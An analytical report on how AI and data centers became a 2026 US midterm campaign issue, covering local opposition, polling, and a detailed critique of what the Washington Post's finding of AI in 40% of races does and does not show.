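# The August 2026 finding that AI is an issue in 40% of US election races

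## How AI and data centers entered US campaigns, 2024 to July 2026

In August 2026 the *Washington Post* counted the issues that candidates for US office list on their campaign websites. It found AI and data centers listed in about 40% of races, ahead of Israel, race and racism, and cryptocurrency. Headlines stated the finding more strongly. Gizmodo's *Report on Candidates for Office Finds AI Is More Talked-About Than Racism* ran under a line calling AI and data centers "a major issue in 40% of U.S. races."

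A race is one contest for one office, with two or more candidates. The races in this report are part of the 2026 midterm elections, held halfway through the president's term. On November 3, 2026, voters filled all 435 seats in the House of Representatives, about a third of the Senate, 36 governorships, most state legislative seats and many local offices. Most candidates first had to win a primary, in which a party's voters pick its nominee. States hold primaries on different dates from March to September. Where one party dominates, its primary usually decides who wins the office. In a crowded primary, a little-known candidate needs an issue the other candidates have not taken up.

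### Why neighbors fight over a building full of computers

Data centers are buildings full of computers. For about two decades before generative AI arrived, they stored files and ran websites, and few people outside the industry thought about them. The largest now cover many millions of square feet, use as much electricity as a medium-sized city and consume millions of gallons of water (Goldman, 2025, *Huge AI data centers are turning local elections into fights*). In Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world, they use 26% of the state's electricity, compared with 4% nationally (Tran, 2026, *How AI Data Centers Are Shaping Politics*).

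A data center can raise household bills because it needs new power stations and transmission lines, and utilities often spread the cost over all their customers. Bills can also rise before anything is built. PJM Interconnection, the grid operator for 13 mid-Atlantic states, holds auctions that pay power producers to guarantee future supply, and auction prices rise when forecast demand rises. New Jersey's electricity rates rose by roughly 20% in June 2025 after one of these auctions. PJM's independent watchdog attributed 70% of the region's price increases over the previous year, or $9.3 billion, to demand from data centers. Tran divides that sum by the number of households and gets $300 to $400 a year for each, which is on the high side because shops and factories buy power too. Some analysts also object that PJM has a record of bad forecasts, so part of the increase comes from the market's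 design rather than from electricity that data centers used.

Water is a more local issue. Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water. The industry uses much less water than farming does, but companies have put many new centers in places that were already short of it. In Newton County, Georgia, residents near a $750 million Meta data center reported that their wells ran dry or went bad shortly after construction began. Data centers also take up land. Meta's site in northeast Louisiana covers 4 million square feet of what used to be a farm.

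Towns and states accept these projects for the money. Louisiana's development agency told Mathur and Sharma (*Data centers are expensive, unpopular*, 2026) that it expects the Meta site to bring in almost $1 billion in taxes over five years and to pay construction workers $1.3 billion. The head of Georgia's Chamber of Commerce told them that one center near his home would yield more property tax than all the county's residents combined. But the centers create few permanent jobs (300 to 500 at the $10 billion Louisiana site), and states give up substantial revenue to attract the builders. NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026) cites estimates by the watchdog group Good Jobs First that tax breaks cost Georgia $2.5 billion in a single year, Virginia $1.6 billion and Texas $1 billion. Companies also often have local officials sign nondisclosure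 agreements. In Hermantown, Minnesota, city, county and utility officials had discussed a Microsoft project for over a year before residents heard of it.

A county board or town council usually decides whether to approve a data center, and it treats the application much as it would one for a Walmart. This largely explains why AI entered politics through data centers. Residents have no say in how an AI company trains or sells its systems, but they can contest a zoning permit, and the officials who grant it have to stand for election. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) makes the same argument.

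### From courtship to complaint

In 2024 governors of both parties wanted data centers. In Louisiana, which has a Republican governor, the new head of the state's development agency heard her first data center pitch fifteen minutes after her appointment and pursued it eagerly. Maryland's Democratic governor, Wes Moore, signed a bill that year to remove obstacles to building them, and later vetoed one that would have studied their effects. JB Pritzker of Illinois, also a Democrat, had signed tax breaks for the industry in 2019. In 2025 Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, declared his state "all in on AI" and celebrated a $20 billion investment by Amazon. Axios' *Dems' big AI retreat* (2026) lists what politicians saw in such deals: jobs, support from building unions, a way to compete with China and goodwill from Silicon Valley executives. In July 2025 President Trump ordered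 federal agencies to speed up data center permits.

Voters in Warrenton, Virginia, voted out their town council in 2024 after it approved an Amazon data center. Between April and June 2025, local resistance blocked or delayed 20 projects worth $98 billion, according to the research group Data Center Watch. That was two-thirds of the projects the group was tracking. In Arizona, the conservative suburb of Chandler and the progressive city of Tucson each fought data center projects.

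That autumn the subject reached state campaigns. In the races for governor of Virginia and New Jersey, the Democrats, Abigail Spanberger and Mikie Sherrill, wanted data centers to pay more toward the grid, while the Republicans wanted to attract more data centers. Both Democrats won. In Georgia, one of about ten states that elect their utility regulators, Democrats took two seats on the Public Service Commission by more than 25 points. One of the winners, Peter Hubbard, had told voters that data centers paid five cents per kilowatt-hour while households paid 21. These results aren't clear evidence of how voters felt about data centers, because the candidates ran mainly on the cost of living and voters could be angry about their power bills without having a view on what raised them.

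Positions on data centers did not follow party lines. In Prince William County, Virginia, the Republican and the Democrat running for the same seat on the county board both called for a ban on new data centers. In *Data center boom creates political conundrum for the GOP* (December 2025), Portuondo found that congressional Republicans were also divided. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri warned that prices would go "way, way, way up," as he said they had in Virginia. Most of his colleagues thought the race with China ruled out any slowdown.

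By then environmental groups were asking for a national moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building data centers, but many Democrats in Congress had told Portuondo that this wasn't the solution. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, also called for one later in December. At the end of February, Cama, Davidson and Fertig (2026) wrote in *Underdog Democrats lean into data center concerns* that "few others are following his lead." By early April Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, had put the moratorium into a bill.

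The first campaign platforms on AI and data centers came from candidates who were behind. Jason Esteves, who had 3% in an October poll of Georgia's Democratic primary for governor, published a data center plan in December 2025 that would end the industry's subsidies. On January 8, 2026, Francesca Hong, a socialist state legislator running for governor of Wisconsin, announced a "Control-Alt-Delete" plan for AI that began with a pause on data center construction, according to Semafor's *Progressives' Midwest insurgency is powered by the growing data center backlash*. The same month, Abdul El-Sayed, then third in polls of the Michigan Senate primary, issued "Terms of Engagement" that would require data centers to buy all their own energy and pay penalties if they didn't create the jobs they promised. In New York, Alex Bores made regulating AI itself a main theme of his run for the House.

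Republican outsiders did much the same. James Fishback in Florida and Casey Putsch in Ohio, both long shots for governor, campaigned loudly against data centers, according to Heatmap's *Data Centers Are Already Dominating This Year's Elections*. In Michigan, the Republican Tom Leonard wanted a one-year moratorium. The issue appealed to such candidates because the favorites in both parties had spent years courting the industry and couldn't easily take the same position.

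In February 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois proposed suspending his state's data center tax incentives for two years, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania called for more oversight, and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland set out conditions that projects in his state would have to meet. All three faced reelection in November. Other governors continued to support data centers. Tate Reeves, the Republican governor of Mississippi, compared a halt to construction with "civilizational suicide" in a post that Heatmap quoted.

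### What the polls measured

The governors were reacting to a change in public opinion that already showed in polls. Heatmap, a climate and energy news outlet, had its pollster repeatedly explain that data centers house the servers behind the internet, apps and AI, and then ask, "Would you support or oppose a data center being built near where you live?" In the first poll, 43% supported it and 42% opposed it. Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise* dates that poll to August 2025; other accounts say September and put support at 44%. In February 2026, 28% of 2,091 registered voters were in support and 52% were opposed. By May, opposition had reached 71%.

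Gizmodo's *Americans Are Starting to Really Hate Data Centers* reported this as a swing of 49 points in nine months. The share opposed rose by only 29 points, from 42% to 71%, so the 49 points must refer to net support (support minus opposition), which counts twice anyone who switches sides. Net support started at about +1, so a 49-point fall leaves roughly 23% in support.

Gallup first asked about data centers in a survey conducted March 2–18, 2026. Jeffrey Jones's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, published May 13, reports that 71% of respondents opposed a data center in their area "to support artificial intelligence, or AI, technology in the U.S.," including 48% who were strongly opposed. Respondents had four choices, from strongly favor to strongly oppose. In the same survey, Gallup asked about nuclear power plants in nearly the same words, and 53% opposed having one nearby.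 In 25 years, Gallup has never found more than 63% opposed to a nearby nuclear plant.

In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, the share of people opposing new data centers in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% between June 16 and July 19 (*Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*, 2026). The second survey sampled 1,320 adult citizens and had a margin of error of 3.5 points. Majorities of Democrats (69%), Republicans (54%) and independents (53%) opposed new local data centers.

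Other firms got quite different levels. Change Research's (2026) series begins before Heatmap's. Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026) covers a YouGov survey of 1,000 people, and Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) covers a survey by Milltown Partners, a consultancy that advises leading AI labs. The British firm Public First polled for the news organization POLITICO in January and for the technology think tank ITIF in August. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans' Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) reports the August poll.

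| Poll | Date | Where the center would stand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | local area | 51% in support, 26% opposed |
| Pluribus News, on Heatmap's poll | August 2025 | near where you live | 43% in support, 42% opposed |
| Axios, on YouGov's poll | November 2025 | in your area | 40% in support, 32% opposed |
| Change Research | December 2025 | local area | 36% in support, 52% opposed |
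| Cama and colleagues, on Public First's poll | January 2026 | within 3 miles of home | 37% in support, 28% opposed |
| Heatmap | February 2026 | near where you live | 28% in support, 52% opposed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | February–March 2026 | in your area | 21% in support, 49% opposed |
| Gallup | March 2026 | in your area | 27% in favor, 71% opposed |
| Change Research | April 2026 | local area | 25–26% in support, 65% opposed |
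| Gizmodo, on Heatmap's poll | May 2026 | near where you live | 71% opposed |
| Axios, on Milltown's poll | June 2026 | near home | 38% in support, 34% opposed |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June–July 2026 | in your area | 14% in support, 61% opposed |
| NationofChange, on Heatmap's poll | August 2026 | near where you live | 75% opposed |
| ITIF, with Public First | August 2026 | in your community | 26% in support, 46% opposed |

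Every pollster that repeated its own question found opposition to data centers rising. The level of opposition varies between pollsters, partly because they offered different answer choices. Annenberg let people say they neither supported nor opposed a data center, and a quarter did so in the summer, while Gallup did not offer that option. Among people who took a side, opposition was similar in surveys from about the same weeks in spring, at 70% in Annenberg's and 72% in Gallup's.

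By the same arithmetic, Milltown's June poll still had only 47% opposed, while Annenberg was finding about 81%. Milltown's clients are a reason for caution but don't prove the poll was flawed. Even its respondents favored a moratorium on new data centers by 49% to 16%.

Politicians talked mostly about electricity bills, but bills don't seem to be the main reason people object to data centers. When Gallup asked opponents in April for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources (18% water, 18% energy), and about one in five named economic costs of any kind, including bills. Opposition was 73% among people who worried about energy supply and prices, and 65% among those who didn't. The gap was much wider for worry about the environment, 78% against 52%. In the YouGov survey, two-thirds of respondents expected a data center to push up local power prices, but worries about a community's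 quality of life counted for twice as much as that expectation in explaining who supported one. Most people seem to believe that data centers raise bills, including many who would accept one.

Few of the opponents had a particular data center in mind. Fortune's *Data center opposition goes national despite only 8 percent living near one* (2026) reports that only 8% of Americans knew for sure of a data center near their home, and another 15% thought there might be one. The headline slightly overstates the case, because the Pew Research Center estimates that 38% live within five miles of one, many without knowing it.

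In Annenberg's data, opposition to local data centers rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country stayed flat (42%, then 39%, within the margin of error), as did the 68% who thought government had done too little to regulate it. Frequent users of AI were much less gloomy about the technology than people who never used it, but almost equally opposed to a data center nearby. These results only partly support the common reading that people oppose data centers because they fear AI as a whole and cannot vote on it. People may have begun to express an old unease about AI by opposing data centers in 2026, but counting "AI and data centers" as a single campaign issue combines opinions that moved separately.

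### Opinion and salience

In all of these surveys, the pollster brought up data centers. Such questions measure people's opinion of an issue once it is mentioned, but not its salience, which is how much it matters to voters when they choose. To measure salience, a pollster has to ask a different question, such as an open-ended one about what is on people's minds. A voter can strongly dislike data centers and still choose a candidate based on immigration or grocery prices. Gallup's finding that 48% were strongly opposed measures the intensity of their opinion but not its salience, because Gallup didn't ask them what else they cared about.

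By spring 2026, more than 60% of both Republicans and Democrats told Ipsos that government should regulate AI and that its development should slow down. Yet when Ipsos asked people openly what was on their minds, "AI and data centers aren't rising to the top of the list," its lead pollster, Alec Tyson, told The Verge, "at least not yet" (Feiner, *AI backlash is coming for elections*, April 21). The economy and immigration dominated people's concerns, and Tyson thought a new issue had to be an acute worry to compete with them. In February, Cama and colleagues had similarly judged the data center debate "far from being a top-tier midterm subject."

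Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group that favors AI regulation, gave Feiner a more hopeful account. He said pollsters kept telling him that they had never seen an issue climb so fast, and that voters who didn't raise AI themselves cared a lot once someone connected it to prices or jobs. Those voters were still prompted, so this doesn't really answer Tyson's point. Carson also conceded that it was hard to vote on AI because candidates' positions didn't clearly differ. In the Prince William County race, for example, both candidates wanted a ban, so a resident who cared only about that issue couldn't choose between them.

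Local elections often do offer that choice, because voters know which council members approved a particular project and a challenger promises to stop it. Incumbents lost several such races that spring. In Festus, Missouri, four council members lost their seats over a $6 billion data center. In Edgecombe County, North Carolina, David Batts warned the commissioners who had approved a data center near his home, "We will primary you," and then unseated a four-term incumbent in the March Democratic primary. In Stokes County, also in North Carolina, two commissioners lost days after voting for a project.

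Results were mixed in races for higher office. In North Carolina, two congressional candidates backed by AI companies, one from each party, won their primaries against opponents who had been more critical of data centers. In Texas, the Republican agriculture commissioner, who wanted to keep data centers off farmland, lost his primary to the governor's preferred candidate. Tyson's caution is compatible with the local upsets, because an issue can decide a council seat in one town and barely register in a national survey.

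### The early summer of 2026

*Most battleground House races have data centers on the way* (Allen and Baustin, 2026), published by POLITICO on June 11, reported that 40 of the 69 competitive House districts (58%) had data centers planned or under construction, more than 200 in all. It used records from Data Center Map, a firm that tracks the industry. The count measures exposure, and in a district of around 750,000 residents, a single project at one end may mean nothing to people at the other. Showing that battlegrounds are unusual would also require a comparable figure for safe districts, and data centers are common nearly everywhere. Still, in most of the contests that would settle control of the House, a candidate could expect a question about a specific local site. AI-focused super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates, had also put $43.3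 million into congressional races by mid-July, according to WYSU (2026).

On June 23, J. Stuart Adams, president of the Utah Senate and the state's most powerful legislator, lost his Republican primary. He had helped advance Stratos, a proposed data center in Box Elder County. The plans covered about 40,000 acres, with talk of 9 gigawatts of power, roughly the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Protesters had gathered at the state Capitol in May. Adams conceded on the basis of an unofficial count late on election night, which gave Stephanie Hollist, a former university lawyer, 43% of the vote, Adams 35% and a third candidate 22%.

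Local reporters gave the Stratos data center much of the credit for Adams's defeat. Ballard (2026) took this view in *Data center backlash helps sink Utah Senate President Stuart Adams in primary*, and KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers* reports that two Box Elder County commissioners also lost. The data center was one of several factors. In the *Salt Lake Tribune*, Stern's *Utah lawmakers Stuart Adams (senate president), Dan McCay and Trevor Lee* (2026) mentions "a series of controversies" besides Stratos, as well as hundreds of thousands of dollars in spending on the race. Deseret News' *Inside the $100K 'hardcore conservative' campaign to oust Utah's Senate president* (2026) describes how conservative and liberal groups had both been attacking Adams for weeks, and two other Republican legislators lost the same night. Still, the commissioners' defeat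 fits the pattern of Festus and Stokes County, where residents punished the officials closest to a project. Adams's defeat extends that pattern, because he represented Layton, which is in a different county from Stratos, and the voters who removed him weren't going to live next to it.

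## The August 2026 analysis: what was counted and what 40% means

On August 14, 2026, the *Washington Post* published the count behind the 40% figure. Gizmodo reported two days later that AI had become an issue in 90% of states. On August 26, Desjardins and Anderson gave the same figure as "at least 45 states" in the PBS NewsHour segment *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, and said data centers made up the largest share of the AI policies on the websites "by far."

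AI and data centers ranked above cryptocurrency, Israel, race and manufacturing, and very slightly below guns and gun violence. Neither Gizmodo nor PBS gives the rest of the ranking, so their reports don't show where AI placed overall.

The 40% comes only from the *Post*'s website analysis, which measured how widely candidates raised AI. A different *Post* study from the same month, easily confused with this one, looked at candidates' online posts from 2024 to 2026 and, as Brookings describes it, measured whether they spoke well or badly of data centers.

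The reported findings don't show that AI is a "major" issue in those races. Gizmodo and PBS both used that word, and the *Post* seems to have used it too, since the web address of the article Gizmodo links to includes the words "major election issue." The *Post*'s reporters may have had other grounds for the word, but a count of websites isn't enough to justify it. A candidate who opens with a ten-page plan for AI and a candidate who mentions it below several other issues each add one website to the count. Gizmodo's phrase "more talked-about" has a similar problem, because the number of candidates who raise a subject is a poor measure of how much they talk about it.

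### One candidate is enough to count a race

Gizmodo wrote that 40% of current races "involve candidates who list AI and data centers as issues." This most naturally means that the *Post* counted a race if at least one of its candidates listed the subject. If so, the share of candidates who listed it is probably well below 40%.

Suppose 40 out of 100 races count, and each race has two candidates. If only one candidate in each of the 40 races lists AI, that is 40 of 200 candidates, or 20%. If both do, it is 80 of 200, or 40%. With four candidates per race, the number could be anywhere from 40 to 160 of 400, or 10% to 40%. In general, with n candidates per race, the share of candidates who list AI is between 40%/n and 40%.

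A middle estimate needs an assumption about how candidates influence one another, and the simplest is that they don't. If each candidate lists AI with probability p, whatever the others do, then the chance that none of the n candidates lists it is (1 − p)^n. That chance has to equal 60%, so p = 1 − 0.6^(1/n).

| Candidates per race | Share of candidates if one lists AI in each counted race | Share if candidates choose independently | Share if all list AI in each counted race |
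|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 23% | 40% |
| 3 | 13% | 16% | 40% |
| 4 | 10% | 12% | 40% |

The table assumes that every race has the same number of candidates. If the number varies, the minimum still holds for the average number of candidates per race, but the maximum can exceed 40%, because the counted races may have more candidates than the others. Races with more candidates are more likely to be counted. If 12% of candidates list AI, a two-person race has a 23% chance of including one of them, and a six-person race has a 54% chance.

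Two and four candidates per seat are both realistic numbers for Congress. In *What We Know About the 2024 Democratic and Republican Parties*, Kamarck and Heetderks (2024) studied the websites of 2,048 House and Senate candidates from that year. About 470 seats were at stake, so there were more than four candidates per seat. They record 866 winners, who must have been primary winners because there were fewer seats than that, so a little under two candidates per seat remained after the primaries.

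The 40% figure therefore depends heavily on whether the *Post* included candidates who had lost their primaries. Suppose again that 12% of candidates list AI and that they choose independently. With four candidates per race, at least one would list AI in 40% of races. With only the two nominees per race, the share would be 23%, assuming nominees were as likely as losers to list AI.

Candidates don't choose independently whether to list AI. Everybody in a race faces the same local projects. Most competitive House districts had data centers on the way, as Allen and Baustin found, and a project that worries one candidate's voters will usually worry the opponent's too. Candidates also respond to each other. In the race for governor of Ohio, the Democrat, Amy Acton, released a plan in July for a "conditional moratorium" on data centers and attacked her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, as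 a friend of big-tech billionaires. By early August both had taken positions, according to WNYC's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026). When candidates who list AI cluster in the same races, their overall share moves up from the middle column of the table toward 40%.

Other pressures work in the opposite direction. An outsider in a crowded primary may adopt the subject because nobody else has, which leaves one such candidate in the race. Clara Ence Morse, one of the *Post* reporters who led the analysis, also told PBS that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to discuss AI on their websites. This difference has little effect on the arithmetic. If Democrats were three times as likely to list AI and every race had one candidate from each party, about 33% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans would have to list it to reach 40% of races. The overall share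 would be 22% rather than 23%.

The independence assumption can be checked against the *Post*'s data. If two candidates per race chose independently, both would list AI in only about one in eight of the counted races. A much larger fraction would mean that candidates had begun arguing with each other about AI. Neither Gizmodo nor PBS reports the actual fraction.

### Which races, and which candidates

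The offices counted are also unreported. "Current races in the U.S." could mean only the roughly 500 contests for the House, the Senate and governorships, or it could include state legislatures, with around 6,000 seats on the ballot, and even county boards. Forty percent would be about 200 races in the narrow case and about 2,600 with the legislatures included. A typical legislative candidate has little staff and a short website, so adding those races would probably lower the percentage for every subject. But state and local officials have more say over data centers than members of Congress do, so the percentage for AI might fall less than for other subjects.

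The number of states suggests that the *Post* did not cover state legislatures. If every race had the same 40% chance of including a candidate who lists AI, a state with only three races would have a 22% chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) of having no such candidate. Repeating this calculation for all 50 states, with only House, Senate and governor's races, gives about four states with no such candidate. The reported figure leaves at most five. With state legislatures included, most states would have had dozens of races or more, and even one state without such a candidate would be very surprising.

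So the *Post* probably looked at races for Congress, perhaps with governors and a few other statewide offices. This inference is rough because races in the same state resemble each other, which makes empty states more common, and because the *Post* may have left some states out or sampled only some legislative races.

Timing could also affect the figure. In mid-August several states had not yet held their primaries, so a count of everyone still running would include whole primary fields in those states but only nominees in the rest. AI would then seem to be a less common issue in the states that had already held primaries, only because they had fewer candidates left. Candidates also rewrite their websites during a campaign, and neither account gives the dates on which the *Post* collected the pages.

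The percentage also depends on how the *Post* treated candidates who had no website, or whose website had a biography and a donation button but no issues. If it dropped those candidates, and dropped races in which nobody had an issues page, the percentage would be higher than if it had kept them all. Gizmodo and PBS give no number of candidates in their reports on the *Post* analysis. By contrast, *AI Data Centers Emerge as a Hot Topic for Political Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a firm's count of more than 700 candidates who had run digital ads about data centers.

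### How a web page becomes an issue

Gizmodo writes that candidates *list* AI as an issue and PBS that they *mention* it, which could be quite different criteria for the count. Many campaign websites have an issues page with a heading for each subject. A strict count would include only headings, while a loose one would include any sentence, such as a line about AI in a paragraph on jobs.

The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), an earlier and much smaller count, separated websites that only mentioned AI from those with specific policy proposals. Researchers reviewed the websites of 30 candidates in late August 2024: the nominees for president and vice president, and Senate candidates in 13 states. They scored a website red if it did not mention AI, yellow if it mentioned AI without a specific policy proposal, and green if it made at least one. The *Post*'s 40% might correspond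 to green alone or to yellow and green together, and the second would be a much weaker finding.

The figures for guns suggest that the *Post* used a fairly strict test. Kamarck and Heetderks found that 70% of congressional candidates in 2024 mentioned guns or the Second Amendment. If every race had the same number of candidates, at least 70% of races should include one who did. If candidates also chose independently, the share would be 91% with two candidates per race and 99% with four. Yet the *Post* ranked guns only slightly above AI, which means guns were an issue in a little over 40% of races, if the ranking is by race.

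Candidates may have lost interest in guns since 2024, but probably not by that much. A wider range of offices could explain some of the gap, though the count of states is evidence against that. The most likely explanation is that Kamarck and Heetderks accepted mentions that the *Post* didn't, perhaps because the *Post* required a separate heading or a policy proposal. If so, the 40% for AI is more impressive, because a looser test would have found AI in more races.

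All of that depends on whether the ranking counts races, candidates or individual policies, which neither account reports. PBS's phrase about the largest share of AI "policies discussed" suggests that the *Post* counted separate policies at some stage. That would give more weight to candidates with many AI policies, such as Abdul El-Sayed. Gizmodo describes the AI section of his website, "First, Do No Harm: AI Under Democracy," as a long list of specific actions, and he has another document on data centers.

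The ranking of two subjects can depend on whether races or candidates are counted. For example, if one candidate in each of 40 two-person races lists subject A, and both candidates in each of 35 races list subject B, then A leads by 40 races to 35, but B leads by 70 candidates to 40. Counting by race therefore favors subjects that mainly one party raises. In 2024 the two parties mentioned guns at nearly the same rate, 69% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats. Mentions of AI are lopsided by party, so AI would probably fall further behind guns in a ranking by candidate.

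It is also unclear who or what did the sorting. There were thousands of web pages to read, and newsrooms now often give such work to a language model and check a sample. Counting by race magnifies small sorting errors. If a program wrongly tagged 3% of the candidates who never mention AI, about 11% of four-person races where nobody mentions it would still count, because one wrong tag is enough. Missed mentions would lower the count, for instance when a candidate puts the AI plan in a separate document that the program doesn't open. Without the error rates, one can't tell which effect was larger.

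### Putting AI and data centers in one category

The *Post* treated "AI and data centers" as a single issue, with subtopics including data centers, jobs, children's safety, police and military use, and competition with China. A race counted if a candidate addressed even one of these. The combined figure is therefore at least as large as the figure for the biggest subtopic, and it can be as large as the sum of the figures for all of them.

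If data centers lead by races as they do by policies, they must appear in at least as many races as any other AI subtopic, but the other subtopics combined could still appear in few races or many. If the *Post* had split the category in two, data centers might have appeared in 35% of races and all other AI topics in 15%, with an overlap of 10%. Or data centers might have appeared in 38% and the other topics in 30%, because most candidates who raised one also raised the other. Both cases give 40% for the combined category, but in the first, a headline about AI that excluded data centers would describe about one race in seven.

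A candidate can also land in this category without having a view on AI. Someone who opposes a data center near the town's wells may never mention AI. It is still reasonable to count that candidate as part of the politics of AI, since demand for AI is why companies are building so many data centers. But the Annenberg surveys found that opposition to data centers rose in 2026 while fear of AI stayed flat, so growth in the combined category might reflect only one of these concerns.

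The ranking has the same weakness, because a subject's place depends partly on how broadly its category is defined. "Israel" is a narrow slice of foreign policy, while "AI and data centers" covers subjects from electricity bills to chatbots for children. If the *Post* had combined Israel with Ukraine and Iran, the larger category might well have ranked above AI. If it had separated data centers from other AI issues, at least one of the two would have ranked lower. Every study of this kind has to make such choices, and Kamarck and Heetderks also use some broad categories, such as "taxes and regulations" and "police/criminal justice reform." We can therefore learn something from the order of two subjects when they are far apart or similarly broad, but almost nothing from AI's narrow loss to guns.

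### What campaign websites are good evidence of

Campaign websites are useful to researchers because nearly every serious candidate has one, including those who never buy an advertisement or interest a reporter. Candidates also control what goes on their websites, so the sites show how they chose to present themselves, while news coverage reflects what editors found interesting and debates reflect what moderators asked.

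Sachleben and Treul used this to study strategy. They collected candidates' websites from every House primary between 2018 and 2022. In most primaries all the candidates belong to the same party, so party can't explain why one of them emphasizes an issue and another doesn't. They theorize that candidates try to set themselves apart by emphasizing whatever advantages they have over the others. If they are right, an issue on a website is evidence that the candidate expected to gain by it. That fits the long-shot candidates who first took up data centers in the winter of 2025–26, but it doesn't guarantee that voters were asking for the subject.

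Voters sometimes pushed candidates to take up the issue. William Lawrence, a Democrat running for Michigan's 7th congressional district, told WNYC that data centers "weren't on our radar" when his campaign started in August 2025. He made them central to his platform because voters kept raising them, and he won his primary against two more moderate Democrats. Cases like his make the Post's website analysis useful indirect evidence about the public, or at least about the people who attend campaign events and talk to candidates. Those people are not typical voters.

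The think tank Brookings has done this kind of work the longest. It has studied House and Senate primaries for about a decade (*Intraparty tensions shape the 2026 midterm primary landscape*, 2026), and Kamarck and Muchnick continued the series into this year's primaries in *Electability over ideology* (2026). In the 2024 round, Kamarck and Heetderks counted by candidate and gave the totals for each party, so readers can see the number each percentage is based on. For abortion, guns, immigration and other subjects, they recorded candidates' positions as well as whether they raised the subject.

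The count doesn't distinguish between candidates' positions on AI. A candidate who wants a moratorium on data centers and one who wants to build them faster to beat China both list AI on their websites, and either listing is enough for a race to be counted. Morse told PBS that neither party had yet developed a party line on AI, so one can't guess a candidate's position from their party the way one could with abortion. In 2024, AI was not among Kamarck and Heetderks's top seven issues, the lowest of which, health care, came up on 51% of websites. This is consistent with AI being a new campaign issue, but it doesn't show how much the issue has grown, because the two counts used different rules and neither Gizmodo nor PBS reports what the *Post*'s method would have found in an earlier year.

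Websites are weaker evidence of priorities than television advertisements, mainly because adding an issue to a website takes little money or effort. A television advertisement costs money and has room for only one or two subjects, so a candidate who runs one about data centers gives up the chance to use it for another issue. A website has room for many issues, and candidates can add a paragraph on AI in an afternoon. They may do it just to answer one questionnaire or please one donor.

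Writing campaign positions became even easier in 2026, because a language model can produce them on many subjects as easily as on one. Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026) quotes an October *New York Times* report that "money-strapped campaigns, eager for shortcuts" had rapidly adopted AI tools.

Campaigns also had a new reason to write more. According to Bailey and Torres (2026), in *Campaigning for Hearts, Minds, and Models*, some campaigns have begun writing their websites for AI assistants as well as for voters, donors and reporters. Voters ask chatbots to compare candidates on the issues, and the chatbots search the web for their answers. WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026) reported in August that campaigns were starting to rework their question-and-answer pages and policy positions "that used to be brief" with chatbots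 in mind. If websites are getting longer, every subject will appear in more races than it did in 2024. That would make a rise over time hard to interpret, but would affect comparisons between subjects in the same year less. It is unclear how many campaigns have done this, and I expect it to account for a small part of the 40%.

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports a Change Research survey of 1,892 people in May 2026, in which 57% thought they were likely to use candidates' websites to learn about the people running. That was fewer than for news articles (68%) but slightly more than for social media (53%), and only 15% expected to use a chatbot. People tend to overstate such plans, so the share who actually read candidates' websites is surely smaller.

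A count published after the election shows how much the choice of sources and candidates matters. *How Dems Ran 2026* (2026), by the Progressive Change Institute, an advocacy group on the left, found that 60 of the 62 Democrats who won competitive House and Senate races, or 97%, had called for new limits on data centers. The group searched debates, speeches, news articles, ads and social media as well as websites, and one quotation was enough for a candidate to count. It also covered almost three more months of the campaign and included only winners from one party in close races. So its 97% and the *Post*'s 40% can both be correct. They don't show that Democrats with a position on data centers won more often, because the group left out the losers.

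### Whether a listed issue is a major one

By late August, journalists were describing data centers as central to the campaign. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms* (2026) placed them "at the epicenter of the midterm elections." The best check on this claim from the same summer is a Pew Research Center survey conducted July 6–12, which asked registered voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted to hear their district's candidates for Congress talk about. This comes much closer to measuring how important the issue is to voters than the polls that asked about data centers directly.

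As Pew Research Center (2026) reports, 29% named something economic, including 15% who named the cost of living. Government ethics and reform came next with 9%, followed by immigration (7%), health care (5%), foreign policy (4%) and Trump (4%). Pew shows only answers that reached 4%, and AI and data centers are not among them. So fewer than 4% of voters named the subject as what they most wanted to hear about, roughly a month before the *Post* found it in 40% of races. The poll may miss some interest in data centers, because a voter worried about them might have answered "cost of living." Voters could also give only one answer, so an issue that many people ranked third would not show up.

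In the same survey, cryptocurrency, manufacturing, and race and racism also fell short of 4%, as did guns. Israel could at most be part of the 4% for foreign policy. Gizmodo compares AI only with subjects that few voters put first, so ranking above four of them in the *Post*'s list doesn't bring AI near the top of voters' concerns.

People who work in politics had a similar view in the spring. In an April survey of senior congressional staff, 6% put AI and data centers among the three issues that would matter most to voters in November, compared with 14% for energy and 93% for inflation and the cost of living (*The Canvass Capitol Hill*, from Punchbowl News (2026)). The staff were guessing about voters, and opposition to data centers rose further after the survey. Brookings' May article on the primaries discusses the cost of living and the war in Gaza as issues that moved younger voters,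 but does not mention AI.

The war also shows how an issue can appear on fewer websites and still matter more in a particular race. In February 2026 the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel lobbying group, spent heavily in a special Democratic primary in New Jersey's 11th district to defeat the front-runner, Tom Malinowski, because he had voted to put conditions on aid to Israel. According to Brookings, the money split the vote among the more traditional candidates and let Analilia Mejia, a progressive who was herself critical of US aid to Israel, win the primary. She won the seat in April.

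## What candidates proposed about AI, by party

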